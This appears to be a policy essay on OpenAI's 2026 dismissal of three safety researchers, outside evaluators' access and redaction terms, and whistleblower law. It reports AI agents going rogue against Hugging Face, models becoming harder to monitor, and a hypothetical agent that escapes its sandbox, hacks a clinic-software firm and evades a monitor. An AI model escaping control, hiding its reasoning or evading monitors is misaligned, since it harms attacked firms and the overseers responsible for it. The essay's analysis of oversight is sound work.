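According to KJZZ, OpenAI also told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The researchers say they never received a written explanation.

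Both sides agree that Signal was used and that OpenAI had asked Korbak to work with METR. In its statement, OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed Balesni's claim that he had permission to discuss the proposal. It also did not mention the leak to The Information, and the person responsible for the leak remains unknown. Greenblatt told the Journal that he was not the source and never shares confidential information with reporters.

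The grounds for dismissing Wang differ from those in the other two cases. She says that the executive gave her access to the inbox for recruiting, that she asked for the access to be removed nearly a year earlier, and that the company's IT staff never removed it. Messages from the inbox appeared among her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake and, she says, reported it to the executive within minutes. If OpenAI objected to something other than the access itself, it hasn't said what. News coverage often describes all three as dismissed for talking to a safety group, which fits Wang poorly.

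The disappearing messages make the other two cases hard to settle. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and it protects a conversation if someone steals a phone. But OpenAI can't read the deleted messages to check whether the researchers shared secrets, and the researchers can't produce them to defend themselves.

OpenAI may therefore have objected mainly to how they communicated, rather than to what they said or to whom. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, so whether they broke it depends largely on what the company had authorised. The three write that nobody had run an investigation like the Hugging Face one before, and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". If so, Korbak may have broken a rule that nobody had clearly stated. OpenAI calls the policies clear, but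 its public statements don't identify which ones it means.

### When the danger is itself the trade secret

A rule that allows general warnings and forbids technical details would have covered some of what the researchers wanted to say. Anyone at OpenAI could warn that models are becoming harder to monitor, because the company says so. On 10 November its researchers published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026). The study uses two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how far it can control what it writes. OpenAI's researchers found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Korbak is a co-author, and a note in the paper says he did the work while at OpenAI.

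A warning about one company's next model is different, because naming looped layers as the danger gives away part of the trade secret. If the insider said only that "a new design" is dangerous, other experts couldn't tell whether the design was a small change or a large one. Pachocki's defence of Astra depended on the size of the change. To judge that independently, an expert would need to know how many layers the model has and how often it loops them.

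Balesni's stripped proposal was a sensible attempt to get round this, because it let him argue against a whole class of designs without saying whether OpenAI was using one. It is hard to know whether it worked, because neither version appears to be public. A reader who knows where the author works can still learn something from a carefully edited proposal. Specialists such as Greenblatt are the outsiders best able to assess a warning, but they would also need fewer hints than a journalist to guess what the insider left out.

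It is also unclear whom the secrecy protects. Keeping the design confidential helps OpenAI stay ahead of its competitors and might also stop them from building less monitorable models. OpenAI can sincerely cite the safety reason while benefiting from the commercial one. An engineer trying to apply a rule based on the content of a disclosure would have to decide which reason mattered more, probably without knowing what competitors were already doing.

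Choosing the right recipient works better here. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the 2025 paper recommended that developers evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the European Union's code of practice they file this information with the AI Office. An official there could examine the design without giving it to a competitor. Private evaluators may not be able to see the design. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR but excludes "model architectures", because it considers the risk of a leak too high. The exclusion is clear to employees, but it could keep evaluators from seeing why a model has become harder to monitor.

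### Should the law protect talks with private safety groups?

Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, as saying that disclosure to an outside safety organisation "is not protected by any law that I'm aware of", and that it probably shouldn't be. California's laws protect reports to officials or within the company. Bullock, who commented before the researchers had given their side, added that the lack of legal protection didn't make the dismissals right, and he withheld judgement until more facts came out.

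He doesn't explain in the quoted post why he would leave such disclosures unprotected, but there are good reasons to. Anyone can start a group and say it works on AI safety. Its staff have no legal duty to keep a developer's secrets unless they have signed an agreement, and they change jobs, as Greenblatt did when METR hired him from Redwood. A right to give trade secrets to any such group would almost be a right to give them to anyone. A legislature could partly address this objection by protecting only disclosures to approved groups that accept a duty of confidentiality.

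Bullock's interpretation applies to what the researchers told outsiders, but Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for another reason. He wrote that he had been warning for months that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Korbak could argue that SB 53 protected those internal warnings, though he would need reasonable cause to believe that losing this ability posed a catastrophic danger. A lawsuit might also force OpenAI to show a court the evidence it has kept from the public.

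Koch and two co-writers, Amber Scorah and Alex Turner, argue the opposite, drawing on experience inside a frontier developer and in helping AI whistleblowers. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. On 29 September OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed the company to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, one of whom had been the contact for such an evaluator. Koch and his co-writers conclude that, under voluntary rules, a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest".

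They also argue that OpenAI hasn't earned the benefit of the doubt, since it acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. This is a strong argument against letting a company be the only judge of whether its employees broke its rules, but it doesn't show that these employees followed them or resolve the worry about giving trade secrets to any group that asks. Letting an independent person examine OpenAI's evidence in confidence would address much of Koch's objection without creating a general right to share secrets.

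### Have the dismissals silenced other staff?

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues say they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or to talk to outsiders. Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they "could be next, without being told why".

This is weak evidence of a chilling effect. It comes second-hand from people in a dispute with the company, who may hear mostly from sympathetic colleagues. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noted that OpenAI's staff had said nothing about the dismissals. The staff could be frightened, but they could also be following legal advice to keep quiet, or know something that makes them side with the company.

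Mowshowitz also collected the researchers' earlier posts, which show how much public criticism OpenAI had tolerated. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. These posts give some support to OpenAI's claim that it doesn't dismiss people for their opinions. But colleagues who saw such outspoken people lose their jobs may not believe the official explanation.

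A chilling effect is plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons. If the company had named the offence, such as sending a design document over Signal, other employees could avoid doing that. Because it hasn't, a cautious employee may avoid outside researchers altogether. OpenAI says it keeps individual employment matters private, and Mowshowitz accepts that legal and ethical reasons may prevent it from saying more. It could still publish rules for outside contacts without discussing these three people.

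### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the inquiries since October

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff over alleged leaks before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its team for controlling superintelligent AI, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the same team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said at the time that it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner later said the company used the leak as a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to its board.

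Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI told him exactly which action led to his dismissal. Mowshowitz thinks this made the company look worse, and that the experience may explain why it said so little in 2026. The two episodes show a similar pattern of accusation and denial, but a disputed dismissal in 2024 can't prove what happened two years later.

On 29 October 2026, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Unlike a subpoena, a letter from individual members can't compel him to reply.

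The lawmakers also wrote, citing the New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives internally, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, it helps explain why a worried researcher might also want an outside expert to look at the problem.

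No lawsuit by the three appears to be public. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for METR and three other organisations to assess its safety work. These agreements are the nearest thing to a new rule on outside contacts. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that one of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

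## Can outside evaluators see the details and publish the conclusions?

Apollo Research is one of several groups that now examine AI developers from the inside. The developer shows them confidential material, and they publish their conclusions without the hazardous or proprietary parts. An outside safety researcher who works inside a developer on these terms is called an embedded evaluator.

A company can choose who sees hazardous details, so it can show an evaluator things it would never publish. Someone then has to decide which details to leave out of the public report, and readers have to trust the evaluator about evidence they can't see. They have more reason to trust it if it is free to say when the company removed something important, because otherwise readers can't tell a complete report from a censored one.

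### METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 risk report

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to review the argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team received the full draft on 20 August, with Anthropic's planned redactions marked. The team also saw a critique by Anthropic's own staff and unredacted samples of test data.

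METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its conclusions would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that the model doesn't do an especially large amount of computing between one piece of written text and the next. The argument over Astra's looped layers a year later was about the same property. A developer can confirm this assumption without describing the model's design, so an evaluator can learn some of what matters about an architecture from a checklist while the design stays secret. But the evaluator has to trust the company's answers, and METR could not publish Anthropic's answers or say which assumptions the company had confirmed.

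To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, too few for a strong check, and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Its written questions were more useful. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out anything incriminating. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

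Anthropic also asked METR to say publicly what the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had removed details of how it filters data, trains models and changes them between generations, and of the status of its internal research. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance. The only missing facts that affected its assessment were estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and some differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. On METR's advice, the public version mentions that METR received this information.

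A reader therefore knows what kind of fact is missing and that an outsider who has seen it agrees with the conclusion. SB 53, by contrast, leaves the developer to describe its own redactions. METR's assurance was limited too, because METR couldn't directly verify the computing estimates.

An outside evaluator can also check a developer's stated reason for a redaction. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The report had five redactions, four attributed to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the reason given for the fifth should also have mentioned operational security. These corrections were minor, but a reader without the full text couldn't have made them.

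A weak point of the 2025 arrangement was that METR's NDA required it to submit its review to Anthropic before publication. METR understood informally that Anthropic would check only for leaks and would not judge the conclusions, and Anthropic asked for no changes. But METR mostly agreed with Anthropic, so the review did not test whether that understanding would hold if the conclusions were damning. METR (2026) was more critical. That May 2026 review, for which METR also saw confidential material, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research.

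### How the terms have varied

Other inquiries have given evaluators quite different rights.

| Inquiry | Who saw what | Who could redact | Could the evaluators say that something was missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's report, 2025 | A small METR team: the full report, internal evidence and some staff | Anthropic | Yes, and whether they thought it justified |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR: internal models and confidential facts from four companies | Each company, for its own information | Yes, but METR did so only for redactions highly relevant to its conclusions |
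| Hugging Face inquiry, summer 2026 | Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt: mainly one week of the agents' activity | OpenAI | Yes |
| Pilot at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | One researcher each from METR and Redwood: internal code, documents and some staff | OpenAI | Not independently |
| Anthropic's agreement, October 2026 | Six METR staff: roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, with three exceptions | Anthropic, in categories set beforehand | Yes, and they can dispute it |
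| OpenAI's agreements, November 2026 | Four organisations: selected models, records and staff | OpenAI may ask Apollo for redactions | Apollo can |

**The Frontier Risk Report** covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which confidential facts METR could disclose. METR also wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR then made minor edits.

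METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a "redaction summary statement", in which METR says that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions apart from the gaps noted in the text. The statement is useful, but it depends on METR's judgment of what was important. METR says that it dropped several interesting supporting details without noting the omissions, along with some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant. It also says that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but its public reports are probably somewhat kinder to the companies than its private ones.

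The companies could also leave silently at any time before approving the use of their information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its results and withdrawn, the public would not have known. An industry report produced on these terms could therefore make the industry look safer than it is, even if every sentence is accurate.

**The Hugging Face inquiry** came with a similar statement. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR wrote that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR took no payment from OpenAI. A statement about redactions can't cover evidence that the evaluators never saw, however. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited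 the inquiry to the week of the attack. The inquiry therefore excluded the agents' earlier incidents in training, their later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's handling of the affair.

The team also had little time. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The team had too much material to read properly in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI models, whose output Greenblatt described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. OpenAI published its own report on the whole two months, but it described the events in less depth than METR did.

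**The pilot at OpenAI** ran the same summer on stricter terms. CNA reports that the two researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents and gave the company a 61-page report. They had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. They could not disclose the redactions on their own, but The Wall Street Journal says METR mentioned that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings, presumably with the company's agreement. Readers know that the summary leaves out findings but can't tell how serious the omissions are.

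There was good reason to keep much of that report private, since describing holes in a monitoring system could help someone exploit them. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, although METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Once someone verifies them, the case for secrecy becomes much weaker. Software researchers normally agree on a publication date with the vendor, and a similar date for the fuller report would have been sensible.

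### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools. They have roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

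Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the company's announcement in Spanish, lists three exceptions:

- customer data;
- communications protected by the privilege between lawyer and client;
- details of model architecture.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they contain. This public promise is an improvement on 2025, when METR had only an informal understanding that Anthropic would leave its conclusions alone. METR still can't overrule a redaction. It can embarrass Anthropic by objecting publicly,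 but only if it is willing to strain a relationship it depends on.

The exception for architecture is the most troubling of the three, since customer data and legal advice seldom determine how dangerous a model is. Another person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this leads to disputes. Asking Anthropic to confirm a specific property of a design, as METR did in 2025, could avoid part of the problem, but METR couldn't inspect the design if it doubted the answer.

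Companies have reason to worry about leaks. CNA reports that they fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. METR works with several competing developers, so it is also an attractive target for thieves. It disclosed two security incidents in August, summarised in its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Giving evaluators company laptops reduces the risk because secrets can stay on the developer's own machines.

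Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access, and METR is the only group with this level of access.

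SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Caution about methods makes sense in that field, as the H5N1 papers showed. But Anthropic's power to approve the whole publication also lets it block a harmless sentence saying that its safeguards are inadequate. METR's terms would protect the dangerous details without giving Anthropic that power. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

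METR published two reviews of sections of the same August report within three weeks of the October announcement. One examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and, according to NPR, raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. Outsiders could discuss those findings without access to Anthropic's internal records.

### OpenAI's agreements and the rule on attestation

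OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give each of four groups a narrower task. The company says they receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models, "based on what each evaluation needs", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz collected the terms in thezvi:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would notice.
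- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot tell the public its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two sides intend a longer follow-up in early 2027.
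- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training and help to correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contract job for OpenAI. That seems fair. The work could make models safer, but it is a poor substitute for an assessment that outsiders can read.

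Apollo has published the clearest terms. It will issue two reports that describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes set no deadline for these requests and name nobody to settle a dispute, so Apollo's remedy is that it can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. The word "request" also leaves it unclear whether Apollo could refuse.

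Apollo may never see some of the evidence. It accepts in its announcement that OpenAI can withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", as quoted by Mother Jones. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the wording is Apollo's.) Protecting intellectual property is a broad ground, since it could cover the design of the model under review.

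Apollo's terms also limit how it can use conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a warning from a test, Apollo may not publish that on her word alone. It must either establish the fact independently, for instance from a record, or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

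Such a rule is sound because employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip, and a formal statement puts the company on record. If OpenAI attested to something false, California's Attorney General, who is already suing it for allegedly misleading the public, would have reason to investigate. But the rule gives the company the most control over testimony that no document supports, which may be what only an insider could supply. When Apollo asks for an attestation, it also reveals that someone has made the claim. If only a few people knew the fact, OpenAI could guess who had talked. Readers who learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something can't tell whether it was false, embarrassing or a genuine secret.

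### Promises of employee-like access

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who helped uncover the takeover of the German wiki and founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the agreements fall well short of that. She said their scopes are very narrow, only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack. She values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing".

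Zvi Mowshowitz reports on his blog, thezvi, that Korbak, Balesni and Wang, whom OpenAI had dismissed by then, also see the agreements as a retreat. Balesni recalls seeing evaluators bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and, he thinks, chose credible partners. His main objection is that none of the four partners will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

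OpenAI replies that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance, and that they have a way to obtain statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models.

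OpenAI had examples to follow, even though there are no settled standards. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic then published terms that met much of this proposal, a month before OpenAI signed its own. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed. OpenAI may have had practical reasons to begin with short pilots, which are much better than no assessment, but Altman had promised more than that.

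OpenAI's list of approved employees may help some staff, because those on it know that they may talk to Apollo, though it excludes others who might have something important to say. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that he wants companies to develop clear rules for how staff can interact with auditors, and the list is one such rule.

### Is an employee who talks to an evaluator protected?

Permission from the company is the main protection. An Anthropic engineer who tells METR about a failed safety test shouldn't be in breach of her NDA, because the company has said she may do so. The permission doesn't cover the three excluded categories, so if she can't explain the danger without describing the model's architecture, the agreement gives her no more protection than she had before. Permission to speak also isn't a promise not to retaliate. American employers can generally dismiss people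 without giving a reason, and she probably couldn't enforce the agreement between Anthropic and METR because she isn't a party to it.

If an OpenAI employee approaches Apollo without the company's approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so she would lose her anonymity before she had explained the problem. METR's private interviews at Anthropic in 2025 gave employees more practical protection, although the agreement behind them was weaker in other respects.

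American law adds little protection for employees who disclose details to outside evaluators. The federal trade secret immunity covers disclosures to officials and lawyers, and an evaluator is neither. SB 53 protects a safety employee who reports a serious danger to a colleague with authority to investigate it. A company's lawyers would argue that an embedded evaluator employed by METR is not a colleague, even if she has a desk and a company laptop. A developer could reduce the doubt by making evaluators official recipients of reports under the internal process that SB 53 already requires, and by promising in writing not to punish anyone who uses it.

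In Britain the company's permission could matter much more. Under section 43C of the Employment Rights Act, a worker who follows a procedure authorised by her employer and tells somebody outside the company is treated as having told the employer. If a tribunal accepted that the company's rules were such a procedure, an engineer who followed them to report a danger to an evaluator might need to meet only the easiest set of conditions for legal protection. If she reported outside those rules, the stricter conditions for a wider disclosure would apply.

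## Can a line between general warnings and technical details govern AI incidents?

An engineer who talks to an evaluator, an official or a reporter has to decide how much to tell. The simplest rule is to warn in general terms and leave out the technical details. Whether that rule can govern an AI incident depends on which statements count as general. An invented incident makes that choice easier to see.

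### One incident at five levels of detail

A frontier developer is testing how well an AI agent can break into computers. The agent escapes from the test environment and enters the systems of a firm that runs appointment software for clinics. It disguises what it is doing, and the company's monitoring software misses most of it. The company discovers the break-in within days, waits five weeks to tell the firm, and never reports it to any government. An engineer on the safety team complains to her manager, who does nothing. She could now tell somebody else any of five things:

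1. The opinion: "I no longer trust this company's safety culture."
2. The outcome: an agent left its test environment and broke into another firm, and the company told the firm five weeks late.
3. The miss rate: the company's monitoring missed 60 per cent of the agent's actions.
4. The design: the company built the model with looped layers, which let it reason more without writing anything down, and this made the failure hard to see.
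5. The method: the exact steps the agent took to get out.

The table assumes that she has safety duties, that no non-disparagement clause binds her, and that she has reasonable grounds to believe the company broke the incident-reporting rules in California and the EU. The last three columns list the people she, or a colleague in the same position in London or Paris, could lawfully tell.

| What she says | Confidential? | Hazardous to the public? | Can outsiders check it? | California | UK | EU |
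|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opinion | No | No | No | Anyone, but no whistleblower law protects her job | Anyone, but it is not a protected disclosure | Anyone, but the Whistleblower Directive doesn't protect her |
| The outcome | Yes, until somebody publishes it | Barely, once the firm has closed the way in | Yes, by asking the firm | The Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager, or a safety colleague who can investigate | Her employer; a regulator, if one covers the matter; the press, if she acts reasonably | Her employer; the authorities; the public, if they don't act in time or the danger is imminent |
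| The miss rate | Yes | Somewhat, while the gap is open | Only with the logs | The same people | The same, with more to justify if she tells the press | The same, if she needs it to reveal the breach |
| The design | Yes, as a trade secret | Perhaps, if other companies copy it | Only with access to the model | The same people, in confidence | Her employer or a regulator; the press only with a strong reason | The authorities or the public, but only if she needs it to reveal the breach |
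| The method | Partly, since the flawed software may belong to somebody else | Yes, until somebody fixes the flaw | Yes, by trying it | The same people, in confidence | Her employer or a regulator; publishing it would probably be unreasonable | The authorities, if she needs it to reveal the breach; almost never the public |

The outcome is the easiest statement to check without endangering anyone, because a reporter can call the software firm. The opinion is safer still, but it gives a reporter nothing to check. Outsiders can check the method only by trying it, so nobody should publish it while it works.

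People who praise "general warnings" may mean only an insider's opinion, or they may also mean the outcome of an incident. Treating the outcome as a technical detail would hide almost every incident from the public. If the outcome counts as general, insiders may disclose it, and it is the most useful sentence in the list.

### The case for the line

The rule against explaining how a danger works is short enough to remember, and anyone can follow it, even in a panic. An engineer who wants to rely on SB 53 has to work out whether her duties make her a covered employee, and perhaps whether a danger could reach 50 casualties, and she may need a lawyer for both. Under the simpler rule, she will sometimes leave out more than she had to, but that mistake, unlike publishing a dangerous method, can be corrected later.

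The line also allows people to criticize a company. The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind stopped people from saying things that revealed no secrets. A company that accepts the line can keep its NDA, but it can no longer justify a ban on disparagement.

People can give many warnings while revealing little or no secret information. Jacob Coxon's resignation thread contained no technical detail, yet staff at several companies reacted to it. The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". Six people told the reporters that some AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development. The attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed many of these people, so the thread may have been more an occasion to speak up than the reason for their concern. Still, it helped them start a conversation with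 managers who could act.

Some research on disclosure supports a similar division. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that describing how a company trains its models to behave well generally won't reveal specific vulnerabilities, but details of a particular safeguard, such as an internal monitoring setup, could. It suggests giving high-level or redacted accounts of safeguards. At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants favoured sharing the broad lessons of risk models widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Both works concern what companies choose to release, not what insiders disclose. But they suggest that people who worry about misuse don't think everything must be kept secret.

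### Objections to the line

A vague warning is easy to dismiss. If the engineer offers only her opinion, a spokesperson can reply that the company takes safety very seriously, and readers will believe whichever side they already trusted. Her opinion deserves about as much weight as a research claim whose evidence can't be shared even in confidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal addressed to a large machine learning conference, would apply a strict rule to such claims, letting authors keep them in a paper but no longer counting them as strong scientific support.

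This objection defeats a line that permits only opinions. It is much weaker if she may also state the outcome, since the firm can confirm it. For the miss rate, the NeurIPS proposal has a useful middle tier, in which a confidential panel or approved independent auditors examine evidence that would be risky to publish. An auditor who had seen the logs could tell the public whether the engineer's figure was right or badly wrong without publishing the logs.

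A harder problem is that the company may decide afterwards what was confidential. Under a broad NDA, the outcome is confidential just because nobody has published it. An engineer might think she is giving a general warning until the company fires her for disclosing confidential information. The tiers in the NeurIPS proposal have a similar problem, since an author might label a claim as more sensitive than it is to avoid publishing the evidence, so the proposal makes the labels open to review. A line between general warnings and technical details would also need review, by someone other than the company.

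Even a clear line would not stop a company from giving another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the firing had nothing to do with her concerns. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. Outsiders can't rule out the company's account either. Defenders of the line can fairly reply that every whistleblower rule has this problem, and that courts deal with it by making the employer prove its reasons.

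Some safety problems are themselves design secrets, as the dispute over GPT-6 Astra showed. Instead of naming the looped layers, the engineer could describe the structure of the problem by saying that the monitor reads only what the model writes down, and that the model now writes down less. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop similarly suggested that structural information about a risk model is often more useful than its exact values, which are more sensitive and apply less well to other cases. But a competitor's engineers could probably guess the rest of the design from her description. The objection therefore holds for the design, and the details need to go to somebody who can keep them secret.

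Details that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. For example, the engineer might tell a newspaper the outcome, a colleague might let slip the miss rate, the software firm might publish extracts from its logs, and somebody at the company might give a conference talk about how the monitor selects actions to inspect. An attacker who put these together might work out which actions the monitor ignores. The judge in the hydrogen bomb case accepted this kind of reasoning.

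The argument that separate facts can be dangerous in combination is sound in principle, but it makes a bad general rule, since almost any fact could be part of such a combination. A company could use it to keep the five-week delay secret. Anyone who invokes it should have to identify the other facts, at least to a reviewer in confidence, and explain what the combination would let an attacker do. Knowing how long the company waited wouldn't help anyone break in, so the delay could be disclosed under that test.

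Finally, details can become less hazardous over time. On the day of the break-in, a description of the method could help somebody attack another firm. Once the maker of the flawed software has repaired it and users have installed the repair, the same description mostly helps defenders. The miss rate likewise becomes less hazardous to disclose once the company replaces its monitor. A line based only on how technical a statement is would classify the description the same way before and after the repair, and an NDA may never expire.

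Setting dates to review the withheld details would fix much of this. Release should not be automatic on those dates, because some details, such as the design, might remain worth withholding for years.

### Does American law protect the detail but not the public warning?

For private employees, it largely does. The engineer in California may give the Attorney General the miss rate, the design and the method. SB 53 protects her job because she suspects a violation of it, and the federal immunity covers the trade secrets if she meets its conditions. LawAI adds that employees are protected when they report a critical safety incident itself if they have reasonable cause to believe the company failed to report it. If she tells a newspaper only that she no longer trusts the safety culture, no whistleblower statute protects her.

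This arrangement has some logic. An official can check the evidence and keep it secret, and legislators may not want to force a company to keep employing people who denounce it in the press. But it seems odd if the main concern is hazardous details, because the law protects an employee who gives an official a working method of attack but not one who publicly expresses a worry. The arrangement makes sense if officials act on what they receive. If they don't, the problem goes unfixed and the public isn't warned about it.

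An unprotected warning can still be legal, however. If the engineer has already resigned, the company can't fire her, and if she signed no non-disparagement clause, it would struggle to find grounds to sue over her opinion. Coxon announced that he was leaving when he posted his warning. American staff therefore often have to resign before warning the public, so the public hears mainly from people who can no longer see what is happening inside the companies.

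Protection for people who disclose details also has more gaps than her case suggests. An employee without safety duties has to rely on section 1102.5, which has an exception for trade secrets, and neither law covers contractors. So American rules don't protect everyone who gives details to officials, but they protect more of those people than of those who speak to the public.

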